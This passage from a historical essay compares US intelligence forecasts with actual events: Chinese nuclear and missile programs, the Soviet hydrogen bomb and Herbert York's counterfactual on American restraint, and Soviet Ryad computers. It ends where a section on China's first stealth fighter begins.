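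The evidence improved once China began testing. China made its first two attempts at a thermonuclear weapon in 1966, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1966 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), which draws on US Pacific Command records. It would have been much easier to expect a Chinese hydrogen bomb soon at the end of that year than in 1962.

The forecasts for China's first ICBM went wrong in the opposite direction.

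| Date of forecast | First Chinese ICBMs ready for use |
|---|---|
| April 1962 | In 10 or more years |
| February 1965 | Little chance until after 1970 |
| March 1967 | About 1971 |
| September 1968 | At least three years after flight tests began |
| About 1969 | Possibly late 1972, more likely 1973 |
| 1974 | Not before 1977 |

China did not have an operational ICBM until 1981, according to *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* (Burr, 2000). The 1967 forecast that the State Department passed to Rusk was therefore about ten years too early, and the one in the CIA's *Communist China's Strategic Missile Program and Communist China's Nuclear Program*, written around 1969, was about eight years too early. The vaguer forecasts of 1962 and 1965 were correct because they gave only a minimum wait.

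Photographs had encouraged the analysts to be more specific. The CIA's *Communist China's ICBM and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile Programs* (1968) noted that in early 1967 China seemed to have nearly finished its facilities for testing an ICBM, but that within months it began major new construction at the same site. By 1968 the analysts were more cautious. They acknowledged that China could copy others' work and buy foreign equipment, but thought this did not make up for its shortage of trained people and advanced factories.

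This caution was justified but did not go far enough. China's leaders also changed their priorities. The CIA's *China's Strategic Attack Programs* (1974) found that the nuclear weapons program had slowed since 1971, as the government gave more attention to farming and basic industry and the army lost influence. Relations with the United States had also improved, and China already had some ability to strike back at the Soviet Union. That year, the US Pacific Command expected technical problems to delay a full-range ICBM until at least 1977, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1974 CINCPAC China Assessment*.

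The forecasts for medium-range missiles, which could reach Japan and the eastern Soviet Union, gave dates that were slightly too late. In 1963 the agencies did not expect any to be ready before 1967, and in 1965 they thought 1967 or 1968 possible. China began deploying them in the fall of 1966, but the missiles were mobile and US intelligence did not find them. As late as 1972, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency believed that China had never intended to deploy that model.

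### What the analysts had that was missing in 1949

In 1949 the analysts had no photographs of Soviet reactors and no Soviet nuclear tests to study. By the 1960s they could photograph much of China, and they had good ways of detecting nuclear explosions and missile launches. For Sputnik they also had the Soviet government's public promise to launch a satellite within 18 months.

Photography helped most in 1963, when it revealed the Baotou reactor and gave analysts a starting date to calculate from. It was much less useful for judging activity inside a building, as at the Lanzhou plant, or for finding mobile missiles. It also cannot explain the success of the March 1957 satellite estimate, because the U-2 evidence on the new Soviet launch site did not reach Eisenhower until May.

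Observed tests were a better guide to Sputnik than to a first atomic bomb. The Soviets had been firing rockets from a range at Kapustin Yar since 1947, and by 1957 analysts had firm evidence of an extensive testing program there. They reasoned that anyone who could solve most of the problems of a long-range missile could also orbit a satellite. Tests give no such warning of a first atomic bomb, because the first test that others can detect is the event they are trying to forecast.

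The value of public statements depended on whether the rival had a reason to be honest. The Soviets did, because they wanted credit for a scientific achievement and could hardly hide a satellite that was transmitting a radio signal. Even so, their statements were confusing. In April 1956 the CIA learned that Leonid Sedov, a leading Soviet space scientist, had said the satellites might not be ready during the Geophysical Year. Analysts could not tell whether he was admitting to real difficulties or trying to make the Americans slow down.

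### Right for the wrong reasons

Critics of this view can object that a correct date does not prove the forecaster had good evidence. Two mistakes can cancel out, as they did in the 1963 forecast of the Chinese bomb. The analysts were wrong about which material China would use and years off about when the uranium plant would work, but the plutonium schedule happened to give the right date. The 1957 ICBM forecast also got the date right despite being wrong about the missile.

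The CIA's own review found that even the Sputnik forecast, made in March 1957, was based more on educated guesses than on hard facts, and Scoville said much the same in a 1961 lecture. ORE had described its first forecast of the Soviet atomic bomb in almost the same words. Different assumptions may explain the better result in 1957 just as well as different evidence does. In 1948 the analysts had added three years for Soviet delays, while in 1957 they assumed that the Soviets would try hard to be first.

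The successes were probably not all luck. China worked on plutonium and uranium at the same time, with many of the same scientists and the same political backing, so a schedule for one may have reflected the pace of the whole program. The analysts also usually acknowledged what they did not know. In July 1963 they warned that a hidden reactor could allow China to test at any time. But such a warning lets the forecaster claim some credit whatever happens. Ewing complained about another passage in the same estimate for this reason, calling it a "saving" paragraph.

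A better test is whether the forecasts improved as evidence accumulated, as they should have if the forecasters understood the evidence. The satellite forecasts improved between 1955 and 1957, but the forecasts for the Soviet ICBM got worse after its first flight. Those for the Chinese bomb got worse in August 1964, when the analysts knew more about the Baotou reactor than ever before. The new information was probably accurate, but the bomb did not depend on the reactor.

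## How the choice of milestone changes the verdict: the Soviet hydrogen bomb

In the main US forecast of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, made in June 1953, analysts thought a full-scale Soviet device very unlikely before mid-1954. That forecast looks too late if Joe-4, the layered bomb tested in August 1953, counts as the match, and too early if the first Soviet two-stage test, in November 1955, does.

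### The forecast of June 1953

On 9 June 1953, the US intelligence agencies approved NIE-65, a joint estimate of Soviet Bloc strength through 1957 (CIA, 1953). The United States had tested its first thermonuclear device, Mike, seven months earlier. The agencies wrote that they had "no evidence that thermonuclear weapons are being developed by the USSR". They had noticed only basic research that might be related and a growing Soviet capacity to produce suitable materials.

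The analysts nevertheless considered how a Soviet test might come about. Klaus Fuchs had told the Soviets about early American work on the hydrogen bomb. They judged that the Soviets might use his information to carry out field tests of thermonuclear reactions by mid-1953, but that it was "very unlikely that the USSR could test a full scale thermonuclear device" before mid-1954. Independent Soviet research along other lines might also lead to tests by mid-1954. The Soviets might test advanced models sooner if spies had told them about more recent American work.

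Joe-4 exploded on 12 August, nine weeks after the agencies approved the estimate.

The 14 July draft of the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US Through Mid-1955* (1953) shows how little anyone expected a test that summer. In it, other analysts said they believed that the Soviets had not yet tested a thermonuclear device and thought field testing possible by mid-1954. They added that it would be "unsafe to assume" that the Soviets would not have a workable weapon by mid-1955. The CIA had used the same dates in a draft of early March, although in NIE-65 the agencies had allowed for some kind of test by mid-1953.

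The agencies' lack of evidence was a failure whichever test counts as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014), the Soviet government made the hydrogen bomb a high priority after its first atomic test in 1949. In December 1951 it ordered a test for March 1953. If its scientists had kept to that schedule, the bomb would have exploded three months before the agencies reported that they had no evidence of a program.

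### Boosted, layered and two-stage bombs

Bombs that use fusion differ in how much of their energy comes from it and in what compresses the fusion fuel.

The simplest use of fusion is boosting. A designer puts a small amount of fusion fuel inside a fission bomb. The fission reaction heats the fuel until it fuses and releases a burst of fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium or plutonium before the bomb blows itself apart. The fusion itself adds little energy, but the extra fission produces a larger explosion from the same amount of fissile material.

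The physicist Andrei Sakharov had proposed Joe-4's design, called the *sloika* after a Russian layered pastry. The fusion fuel alternated with uranium-238, the common form of uranium. The bomb worked in four steps:

1. High explosives compressed the whole assembly and set off a fission core.
2. The heat of the core made the fusion fuel react.
3. The fusion reactions released fast neutrons.
4. Those neutrons split the uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself.

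This design relies on chemical explosives to do all the compressing, which limits how much fuel the bomb can burn. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviets' "Joe-4" Bomb Makes its Mark*, it could yield hundreds of kilotons but never megatons.

In a two-stage bomb, radiation from the fission explosion reaches the second stage, which holds most of the fusion fuel, before the blast does. The radiation compresses the fuel much more strongly than chemical explosives could. Designers can increase the yield by making the second stage larger, which is how Mike reached 10 megatons.

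The first Soviet two-stage bomb was the RDS-37. A Tu-16 bomber dropped it on 22 November 1955, and it exploded at a height of 1,550 meters with a yield of 1.6 megatons, according to Atomic Archive's *Joe 6/RDS-37*. Its designers had reduced the yield for the test from about three megatons.

### One forecast, two scores

The Soviets tested Joe-4 about 2 months after 9 June 1953 and a two-stage bomb about 29 months after that same date. The analysts had thought a full-scale device would take at least 12 months. The table compares the analysts' dates, taken as predictions, with the date of each test.

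| Forecast | If Joe-4 is the match | If the two-stage test is the match |
|---|---|---|
| June 1953: full-scale device very unlikely before mid-1954 | Almost 11 months too late | Almost 17 months too early |
| July 1953: unsafe to assume no workable weapon by mid-1955 | Almost 23 months too late | Almost 5 months too early |

The first date was a lower limit and the second was a warning to planners, so neither was really a prediction. The lower limit was wrong if Joe-4 counts as a hydrogen bomb and correct if only the two-stage bomb does. The warning was five months early, but it still served its purpose.

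Read strictly, the June forecast was not wrong in either case. The mid-1954 limit applied only to a device based on information from Fuchs. He confessed in early 1950, about a year before American scientists worked out the two-stage design, so he could not have given that design to the Soviets. Sakharov's layered bomb was a Soviet idea. Joe-4 therefore falls under the sentence about independent research, in which the analysts allowed for a test by mid-1954. But they avoided error largely by mentioning almost every possibility. An official who read the estimate quickly would have remembered that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was very unlikely for at least a year.

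The fairest score probably depends on what the analysts meant by a "full scale" device. Mike was the only one as of June 1953, so they most likely meant something similar. They also treated a field test of thermonuclear reactions as a separate, easier step that might come by mid-1953. If so, the two-stage test is the one to compare with the mid-1954 date, and the forecast holds up well.

Joe-4 does not fit either category, though. It was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, which made it much more than an experiment with fusion reactions, but it fell well short of Mike. The analysts had worked out what a Soviet copy of the American program might produce and said little about a different kind of bomb.

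### How US analysts read the 1953 test

Six months after Joe-4, the agencies interpreted the test in NIE 11-3A-54, the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954). They concluded that the Soviets could make weapons with yields from a few kilotons to about one megaton. The Soviets had apparently used thermonuclear reactions throughout this range to boost the yield of the fissile material, but the reactions had contributed little energy directly.

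Later accounts agree with the analysts more about the type of bomb than about its power. Scientists at Los Alamos who studied the debris found that Joe-4 had a single stage, and a panel under Hans Bethe concluded that fusion supplied no more than 20 percent of the energy. Estimates of the total yield range from 200 to 400 kilotons, so the one-megaton weapon in NIE 11-3A-54 was at least two and a half times as powerful as Joe-4. In a 1955 estimate, the agencies wrote that the Soviets had already used boosting to produce yields of up to 1,000 kilotons, so the one-megaton figure was more than a guess about what an improved version might do.

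"Boosted" was a reasonable description of Joe-4, but it understates what fusion did. Fusion directly supplied 20 percent of the 400-kiloton yield, or 80 kilotons, which is several times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. Its neutrons also split uranium-238 that would otherwise have released little energy. The analysts' hypothetical one-megaton weapon instead used uranium-235, which was scarce and expensive to produce.

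They illustrated the importance of boosting with two hypothetical Soviet stockpiles. Without boosting, the material available at the end of 1953 would have made 180 bombs of 40 kilotons each, or 7.2 megatons. With it, the Soviets could have had 12 one-megaton bombs and 250 smaller ones, for a total of 16.5 megatons. By mid-1957, the totals would have been 32 megatons without boosting and 97.5 megatons with it.

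The analysts had also noticed that the Soviets often did things differently from the Americans, the British and the Canadians. The analysts acknowledged that spies, German specialists and published research had helped, but concluded that the Soviets had carried out their own research with "a high degree of competence". This was a marked change from the low opinion of Soviet science common before 1949.

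### Waiting for a multimegaton bomb

The analysts did not consider Joe-4 equal to Mike, so they still had to forecast when the Soviets would build a much more powerful bomb. The dates they forecast changed a good deal.

On 16 February 1954, the agencies approved both NIE 11-3A-54 and the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US Through 1957* (1954). In the second, they expected the Soviets to keep working on weapons of more than one megaton and thought this could possibly produce a prototype by 1957. If "by 1957" meant by the start of that year, the forecast was 13 months too late.

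Less than four months later, on 1 June, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Main Lines of Policy Through Mid-1959* (1954) said that the Soviets could possibly test weapons "well in excess of one million tons of TNT" during 1954. This was correct as an earliest possible date, but the test came almost 11 months after the end of that year. The agencies did not explain why they had changed their minds. They may have been responding to American progress rather than to anything the Soviets had done, since the United States had tested several very powerful bombs in the Pacific that spring, including one of 15 megatons.

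Soviet tests later in 1954 did not support the earlier date. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* (1955), approved that May, reported that the Soviets had tested many small weapons but made no further progress with large ones. The agencies still thought the Soviets could have weapons of 10 megatons or more by mid-1956.

The first Soviet two-stage test came seven months before that date, but with only about a sixth of the forecast yield. The forecast was therefore slightly too late for the two-stage design and, as far as the agencies knew, too early for a 10-megaton bomb. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (March 1956) credited the Soviets with weapons of up to "a few megatons" and forecast 10 megatons or more by mid-1959.

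### What should count as a match?

The case for treating Joe-4 as the milestone is strongest on political grounds. On 8 August 1953, four days before the test, Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, declared that the Americans were no longer alone in having a hydrogen bomb. The test made his claim believable. Few American politicians or members of the public understood the difference between a layered bomb and a two-stage one, and Joe-4 seemed to vindicate those who had wanted the United States to build the hydrogen bomb. In February 1955, nine months before the Soviet two-stage test, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov declared that the Americans had fallen behind.

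A political milestone is a poor basis for a technical forecast, because Malenkov could have made the same announcement months earlier and analysts could not have checked it. But if the agencies' task was to prevent another shock like the one in 1949, they needed to warn officials about any Soviet test that newspapers would call a hydrogen bomb.

The two-stage test is the better milestone for scientific parity. Only the two-stage design allowed yields of many megatons, and the Soviets first showed that they understood it in 1955. *Soviet Thermonuclear Development*, a note on the Soviet tests of the 1950s, supports Herbert York's finding that Joe-4 was not a "superbomb" and had a much lower yield than one. People use these terms loosely. Atomic Archive's article on Joe-4, for example, calls the device a true thermonuclear bomb and then says that it was arguably not a "true" hydrogen bomb.

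Each country was ahead in some respects, which a single lag of nine months or three years does not show. Joe-4 contained lithium-6 deuteride, a solid fusion fuel that the Americans had not yet used in a bomb. The physicist Lev Landau, who did many of the calculations, also predicted the bomb's yield more accurately than American scientists could have at the time.

The choice of milestone is hardest for military use. The Soviets tested Joe-4 on a tower, but an aircraft could have carried it, and the United States did not yet have a hydrogen bomb that its aircraft could deliver. By that standard, the Soviets were ahead of the Americans. Joe-4's lower yield was also less of a drawback than it sounds, because the radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. A 1.6-megaton bomb devastates only about two and a half times the area that a 400-kiloton bomb does.

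On the other hand, Joe-4 was no more powerful than the weapons that analysts already thought the Soviets could build. NIE-65 had judged that weapons of 200 to 500 kilotons were probably within Soviet capability, and the July draft specified that fission alone would be enough. But such weapons would use more material, so the Soviets could make fewer of them. A planner who cared only about yield would have had little reason to change the estimate after August 1953.

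Two-stage weapons could increase yields much more. In February 1954 the agencies calculated that weapons getting most of their energy from fusion could multiply the yield of part of the Soviet stockpile by about five, without more fissile material. In June they estimated that the yield of the whole stockpile could increase by 5 to 25 times.

Even the two-stage test did not give the Soviets a large force of such weapons. In March 1956 the agencies thought the Soviets had probably not begun producing weapons of more than one megaton before late 1955. They estimated that about 500 Soviet bombers could reach their targets in the United States, but that only a small number could be carrying bombs of up to a few megatons. A planner worried about a full-scale attack with such bombs would therefore have set the milestone later than either test.

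## Whether a rival overtakes a leader that holds back: York's study of the hydrogen bomb

Forecasts of when a rival will catch up usually assume that the leader keeps advancing. In October 1949 the US government's scientific advisers recommended against building the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman overruled them. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked in 1975 what would have happened if Truman had taken their advice. York concluded that the Americans would probably still have tested a multimegaton bomb before the Soviets, and at worst a few months after them.

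### The debate of 1949 and 1950

After the first Soviet atomic test, most officials proposed expanding existing American efforts, such as finding uranium and making atomic bombs. A smaller group wanted a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super and thought could be 1,000 or more times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. Edward Teller had argued for it for years, and his allies included Senator McMahon and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission.

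The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949. They supported making more bomb material, developing battlefield atomic weapons and testing a boosted fission bomb, but all eight opposed an all-out effort on the Super. Six wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop it, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Truman to renounce it and invite other countries to do the same.

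The advisers gave an "imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, and the Americans needed only three. They did not count on the Soviets to hold back if the United States did. The six wrote that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb of its own. Fermi and Rabi added that the United States could probably detect another country's test.

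Supporters of the Super replied that the Soviets were bound to succeed sooner or later. They argued that if the United States held back, it would at best be choosing to become a second-class power and at worst be surrendering.

Most of the commissioners sided with the advisers, but on 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. Klaus Fuchs had signed his confession in London four days earlier. Six weeks after the January order, Truman ordered an all-out program. Hirsch and Mathews (*The H-Bomb*, 1990) think the Fuchs case definitely influenced this second order.

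Within months, the design that Truman had backed turned out not to work. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that it would need enormous amounts of tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen, and that the fusion reaction would probably die out anyway. Ulam and Teller did not devise the two-stage design until early 1951. So when Truman made his decision in January 1950, nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, and York's question is about how soon each country would have invented a workable design.

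### York's two alternative histories

In both of York's alternative histories, the United States renounces the Super but follows the rest of the committee's advice. The Soviets ignore the American example and test Joe-4, their layered bomb, in August 1953, as they did in reality. By then the Americans would have had a 500-kiloton fission bomb, which they actually tested in November 1952 as a backup to the Super. Joe-4 would therefore have matched but not surpassed the most powerful American bomb.

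York thought Joe-4 would have set off an American crash program with broader support than the one of 1950. The real program took about two years and eight months, from the spring of 1950 to the Mike test in November 1952. A program of the same length starting in August 1953 would have produced a test in April 1956. York thought it might have taken seven months less, because the Americans would have had better computers and the results of their boosted bomb test.

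The two histories differ only in when the Soviets test a two-stage bomb.

| History | First American two-stage test | First Soviet two-stage test | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | The Americans, by three years |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | The Americans, by roughly one to three years |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | Either side, by a few months |

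York expected a Soviet delay for two main reasons. Without the Mike test, the Soviets would not have known that a much better design existed, and they would have had no fallout to study. Given the general record of the two countries' weapons work, he also doubted that the Soviets would have taken such a large and original step so soon without help.

Even the worst plausible history did not worry York much, because a country usually needs several years to get from a tested prototype to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. He also described a better outcome, which he gave much less than an even chance. Restraint might have delayed the invention of the hydrogen bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and they might have agreed to limit it.

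### What the fallout could have taught the Soviets

Before Mike exploded, some American officials worried about what the Soviets could learn from its fallout. Vannevar Bush urged the secretary of state to postpone the test, partly because he was sure it would help the Soviets. He had led the panel that reviewed the debris from Joe-1, and knew how much it had revealed about that bomb's design.

Hirsch and Mathews make the strongest case that Bush was right. They interviewed Hans Bethe, who explained that a two-stage bomb compresses its fusion fuel so strongly that nearby uranium absorbs many neutrons and turns into heavier elements. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. Bethe thought competent Soviet scientists could have inferred the compression from such evidence, and called it the "key to the whole business". The British told him in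 1960 that they had learned the secret from debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Bethe thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to use what they learned from Mike, but he admitted he could not prove they had done so.

Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos after Bethe, doubted that the Soviets could have worked out the design from the debris, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. The Swedish fallout specialist Lars-Erik De Geer (1991), in *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb*, gives a reason for such doubts. Swedish scientists had worked out for themselves that the fuel must be highly compressed, but they could not tell from this how to compress it. De Geer thinks surviving plutonium from the fission bomb would have been a better clue, because it would show that the bomb had been separate from the fusion fuel. To find this clue, a laboratory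 must measure neptunium-239 within a few weeks, because half of it decays every 2.4 days.

*On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) reports that Soviet scientists collected debris from Mike only in March 1953, at least four months after the explosion. The neptunium would have been gone by then. The sample also had only about a hundredth of the radioactivity the scientists thought they needed for a thorough isotopic analysis.

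The Soviets' first systematic study of debris from American tests covered those of spring 1954, and even that study missed the main point. It concluded that debris from three American two-stage bombs resembled debris from Joe-4, which had only one stage. The finding comes from a single laboratory's report, but the laboratory's director, Igor Kurchatov, led the whole Soviet project and would probably have known of any better analysis. York was therefore very probably wrong to suggest that Mike's fallout helped the Soviets.

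### How much the Soviets needed the American example

Soviet leaders seem to have misunderstood the Mike test, which might otherwise have helped them by showing that a better design existed. In *The Race Accelerates*, German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the first Soviet two-stage bomb, quotes a memo that Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the atomic project, sent a month after the test. Beria believed that the Americans had tested something similar to the Soviet layered bomb, and he told the scientists to make every effort to finish theirs. In November 1953, a year after Mike, the government ordered a larger layered bomb, which distracted the theorists from the two-stage design.

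Bravo, a 15-megaton American test on 1 March 1954, convinced the Soviets that the Americans had found a method that worked. By then the Soviets had given up on their own version of the Super and were losing hope of making the layered bomb much more powerful, so a two-stage bomb was the only possibility left. They worked out how to compress the fuel with radiation that March and April. York's argument still works if Bravo replaces the test he relied on, because the Americans would not have tested Bravo in his alternative histories either.

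But the Soviets were already close. Andrei Sakharov had suggested in January 1949 that a separate atomic explosion could compress the layered bomb, and the physicist Viktor Davidenko began pressing colleagues to consider a two-stage bomb in 1952, before Mike. On 14 January 1954, six weeks before Bravo, Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich sketched a bomb with two units in one heavy casing. They expected hot gas to compress the fuel and did not realize that radiation could do it, though they noted that more than half the energy started out as radiation.

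The Soviets went from the radiation idea to a test in about 20 months. York's dates of 1957 or 1958 therefore imply that, without American tests, they would have had the idea between about mid-1955 and mid-1957. The January sketch makes the earlier part of that range seem more likely. But Goncharov also recalls that the theorists had serious doubts about the scheme and little enthusiasm for it, so they might have put it aside for a while.

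Spies gave the Soviets one part of the idea. In May 1946 Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had filed a patent for igniting the Super by using radiation to compress a small amount of fusion fuel. De Geer (2018) recalls in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence officer, said he collected the documents from Fuchs in London in March 1948. According to Goncharov, Soviet scientists treated this arrangement as a backup and did not analyze it.

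Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, found nothing in declassified Soviet documents to suggest that the two-stage design came from spying. Even after the Soviets had a two-stage bomb, they were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. Wellerstein and Geist add that the security services would probably have claimed credit for the design if they could, since doing so would have discredited Sakharov, who became a dissident. In *The Nuclear Express*, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman argued that a spy at Los Alamos gave the secret away, but historians called the book's case "sketchy", according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).

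This dispute matters for York's argument because the Soviets could not have stolen a design that the Americans had not invented. If they developed theirs mostly by themselves, American restraint would have delayed them less.

American restraint might also have delayed the Soviet program from the start, though York did not assume this. Soviet scientists had recommendations for a hydrogen bomb program ready by mid-1949, but officials made no new decisions until Truman's announcement. They discussed the program within four days of the announcement and ordered work on two designs on 26 February 1950. If Truman had renounced the bomb, they might have waited longer, or they might have gone ahead soon anyway because Soviet theorists had been studying the subject since 1946.

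### Whether the Americans could have restarted in time

York's timetable also depends on the Americans inventing the two-stage design soon after Joe-4. They would certainly have detected the test, since in reality Bethe's panel analyzed its debris within a month.

It is less certain that the Americans would still have invented the design. In a secret history written in 1952, Bethe said that it "came about by a series of accidents". One was the choice of design for George, a 1951 test in which radiation from a fission bomb heated and compressed a little fusion fuel. The Americans had planned George as a response to Joe-1, and might not have held it if they had renounced the Super. But Ulam first thought of using one bomb to compress another while trying to improve fission bombs, which the advisers wanted to continue. The Soviets also found the two-stage design, which suggests that its invention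 depended less on luck than Bethe believed.

The Americans would also have needed lithium-6 for a bomb that an aircraft could carry. They began building a large plant to produce it in May 1952 and had the minimum they needed by the spring of 1954, according to Goncharov's *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (1997). If they had started right after Joe-4 and worked at the same pace, they would have had enough by about mid-1955, just in time for York's earliest date.

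York's claim that a few months' difference would not have mattered much is better supported. The Soviet bomb of November 1955 could devastate only about twice the area that a 500-kiloton bomb could. In 1956 the Soviets were still testing versions better suited to mass production.

### The case against holding back

York judged the decision knowing how the Soviet program had turned out, which Truman could not know in January 1950. US intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by years, and it later failed to detect the Soviet hydrogen bomb program before Joe-4. If Truman had held back, he would have been relying on the Soviets to reveal their progress with a test.

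In York's worst plausible history, the United States keeps up only because Joe-4 gives it 27 months' warning of the Soviet two-stage bomb. York thought the Americans would need 25 to 32 months to develop their own. If the Soviets had skipped Joe-4 and gone straight to a two-stage test in November 1955, an American program started in response would have finished between December 1957 and July 1958. The Soviets would have been ahead for two years or more, long enough to start building up a force.

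Wellerstein and Geist give a reason to think this unlikely. They argue that the layered bomb was crucial to the Soviet two-stage design because a simplified version of the bomb became the second stage. But nobody in Washington could have known that in 1950.

Supporters of the Super were probably also right that the Soviets would not have settled for large fission bombs. In July 1950 Soviet weapons scientists considered a fission bomb of several hundred kilotons, much like the one in York's alternative histories. They decided it could not replace the hydrogen bomb, which promised almost unlimited explosive power. Truman had already announced the American program by then, so their decision does not show how they would have responded to American restraint.

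York paid less attention to the political risk. In his alternative histories, the Soviets test what they call a hydrogen bomb three and a half years after the United States has publicly refused to build one. Given how Americans reacted to Joe-1 and Sputnik, a 500-kiloton fission bomb would have done little to reassure them. Oppenheimer's opposition to the Mike test counted against him at his 1954 security hearing, even though the United States had in fact tested first.

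Bush thought an agreement with the Soviets to ban hydrogen bomb tests would be a safer kind of restraint. In 1952 he wanted to seek one before the Americans tested their bomb. Each side would have known immediately if the other broke it. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the bomb, so it is impossible to say whether the Soviets would have agreed.

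### York's conclusions without the fallout

York's main conclusion, that following the advisers would not have led to disaster, requires that Joe-4 give the Americans enough warning, that they restart quickly, and that they can outproduce the Soviets. It does not depend on the fallout, because his worst plausible history has the Soviets testing a two-stage bomb in November 1955 without any help from the Mike test.

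York's conclusion that the United States would probably have kept a substantial lead is weaker. Without the fallout, it depends mainly on how much longer the Soviets would have taken if no American test had shown them that a better bomb was possible. They were close enough by January 1954 that a test in 1956 or 1957 seems at least as likely as one in 1957 or 1958. In that case, the Americans might have been first by only a year or so, and the two countries could easily have finished at about the same time.

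## Forecasts about Soviet computers and Chinese fighters, warheads and chip-making machines

Most of the forecasts discussed so far concern bombs and rockets. Governments gave these weapons the highest priority, and a single successful test was often enough to count as catching up. Computers, fighter aircraft and chip-making machines matter mainly when a country can produce many of them. US analysts estimated the Soviet lag in computers fairly accurately. But China's first stealth fighter came two to three years earlier than they expected, and its nuclear arsenal, by their own count, doubled about eight years earlier than they expected.

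### Soviet computers

In July 1959, less than two years after Sputnik, US intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would increasingly threaten the West's overall scientific lead during the next ten years. But in the same National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Science and Technology* (1959), they expected Soviet industrial technology to generally stay behind the West's for the whole decade.

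Soviet scientists built electronic computers almost as early as Western scientists did, but Soviet industry lagged further behind in manufacturing them. In 1970 it produced about 800 computers, while American industry produced about 16,000, according to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971).

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its East European allies decided to copy the design of IBM's System/360, a successful family of mid-1960s computers that could all run the same programs, for their Ryad computers. The CIA's *Foreign Computer Capabilities* (1969) correctly predicted that Soviet capabilities would stay "well below those of the US for the next several years", but it trusted the Ryad schedule too much. Because the Soviets had announced that production would begin in 1970, it inferred that prototypes probably existed already. The Soviets did not test the first prototypes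 until 1971, and they began serial production in late 1972.

The 1971 report forecast more specifically that the Soviets might produce a computer suitable for processing economic data by 1975 if they could buy modern production equipment and know-how from the West. Even then, it would be "a copy of one whose production was mastered in the United States in 1964". The Soviets did obtain much of the equipment, some of it illegally, and by 1975 they were making about 700 Ryad computers a year. The forecast date was about two years too late for the first small Ryads, but about right for larger-scale production.

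The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) estimated that the Soviets had been counting on making 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975 but would probably make only a few hundred. This forecast was somewhat too low, but it was much closer to actual output than the Soviet goal was.

Analysts took longer to see how copying would affect the lag. In 1973 they called copying IBM a sound idea because it would save development costs and give the Soviets access to IBM's large stock of programs. They noted, however, that having an IBM machine to inspect would not make it easier to move from the laboratory to mass production. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimated that East German engineers had spent at least 7,000 person-years dismantling, measuring and analyzing IBM equipment just to reach production prototypes.

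The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) was the first to conclude that the Soviet lag behind new IBM products "will increase". It attributed this to the Soviets' commitment to staying compatible with IBM's designs. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) still forecast that the American lead would grow, but only slightly.

| Year of report | Soviet lag at the time | Forecast |
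|---|---|---|
| 1971 | At least one design generation | At best a 1964 computer by 1975, a lag of 11 years |
| 1977 | Roughly 10 years | Larger Ryads with good disks and printers in the 1980s |
| 1980 | About 7 years in the mid-1970s | Early-1970s computers in the late 1980s, a lag of about 15 years |
| 1985 | 7 to 8 years for mainframes by date of first delivery | A slightly larger lag by 1990 |

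The reported lags vary partly because analysts measured different things. In 1985, their estimate of the Soviet lag in mainframes was about four years longer when they counted quantity, quality and value for money as well as first deliveries.

The 1980 forecast seems to have been too pessimistic about the best Soviet machines. The second Ryad generation, which copied IBM computers of the early 1970s, was in production by 1980, so the forecast implied that the Soviets would be using nothing better almost a decade later. But by 1984 they were probably producing the first model of a third generation. Both earlier generations had arrived seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts, so copying had kept the Soviets behind, but the gap had not clearly widened.

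These forecasts support the view that analysts do well when they have evidence. The Soviets and their allies showed Ryad computers at trade fairs and described them in catalogs, and an American manufacturer examined the East German model. But the CIA supplied both the forecasts and the later figures, so comparing them would not reveal a consistent misjudgment of Soviet quality. It is also easier to predict correctly that a rival will stay far behind than to predict the year it will catch up.

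### China's first stealth fighter

A fifth-generation fighter combines stealth, which makes it hard to detect by radar, with advanced sensors. The first, the American F-22, entered service in 2005.

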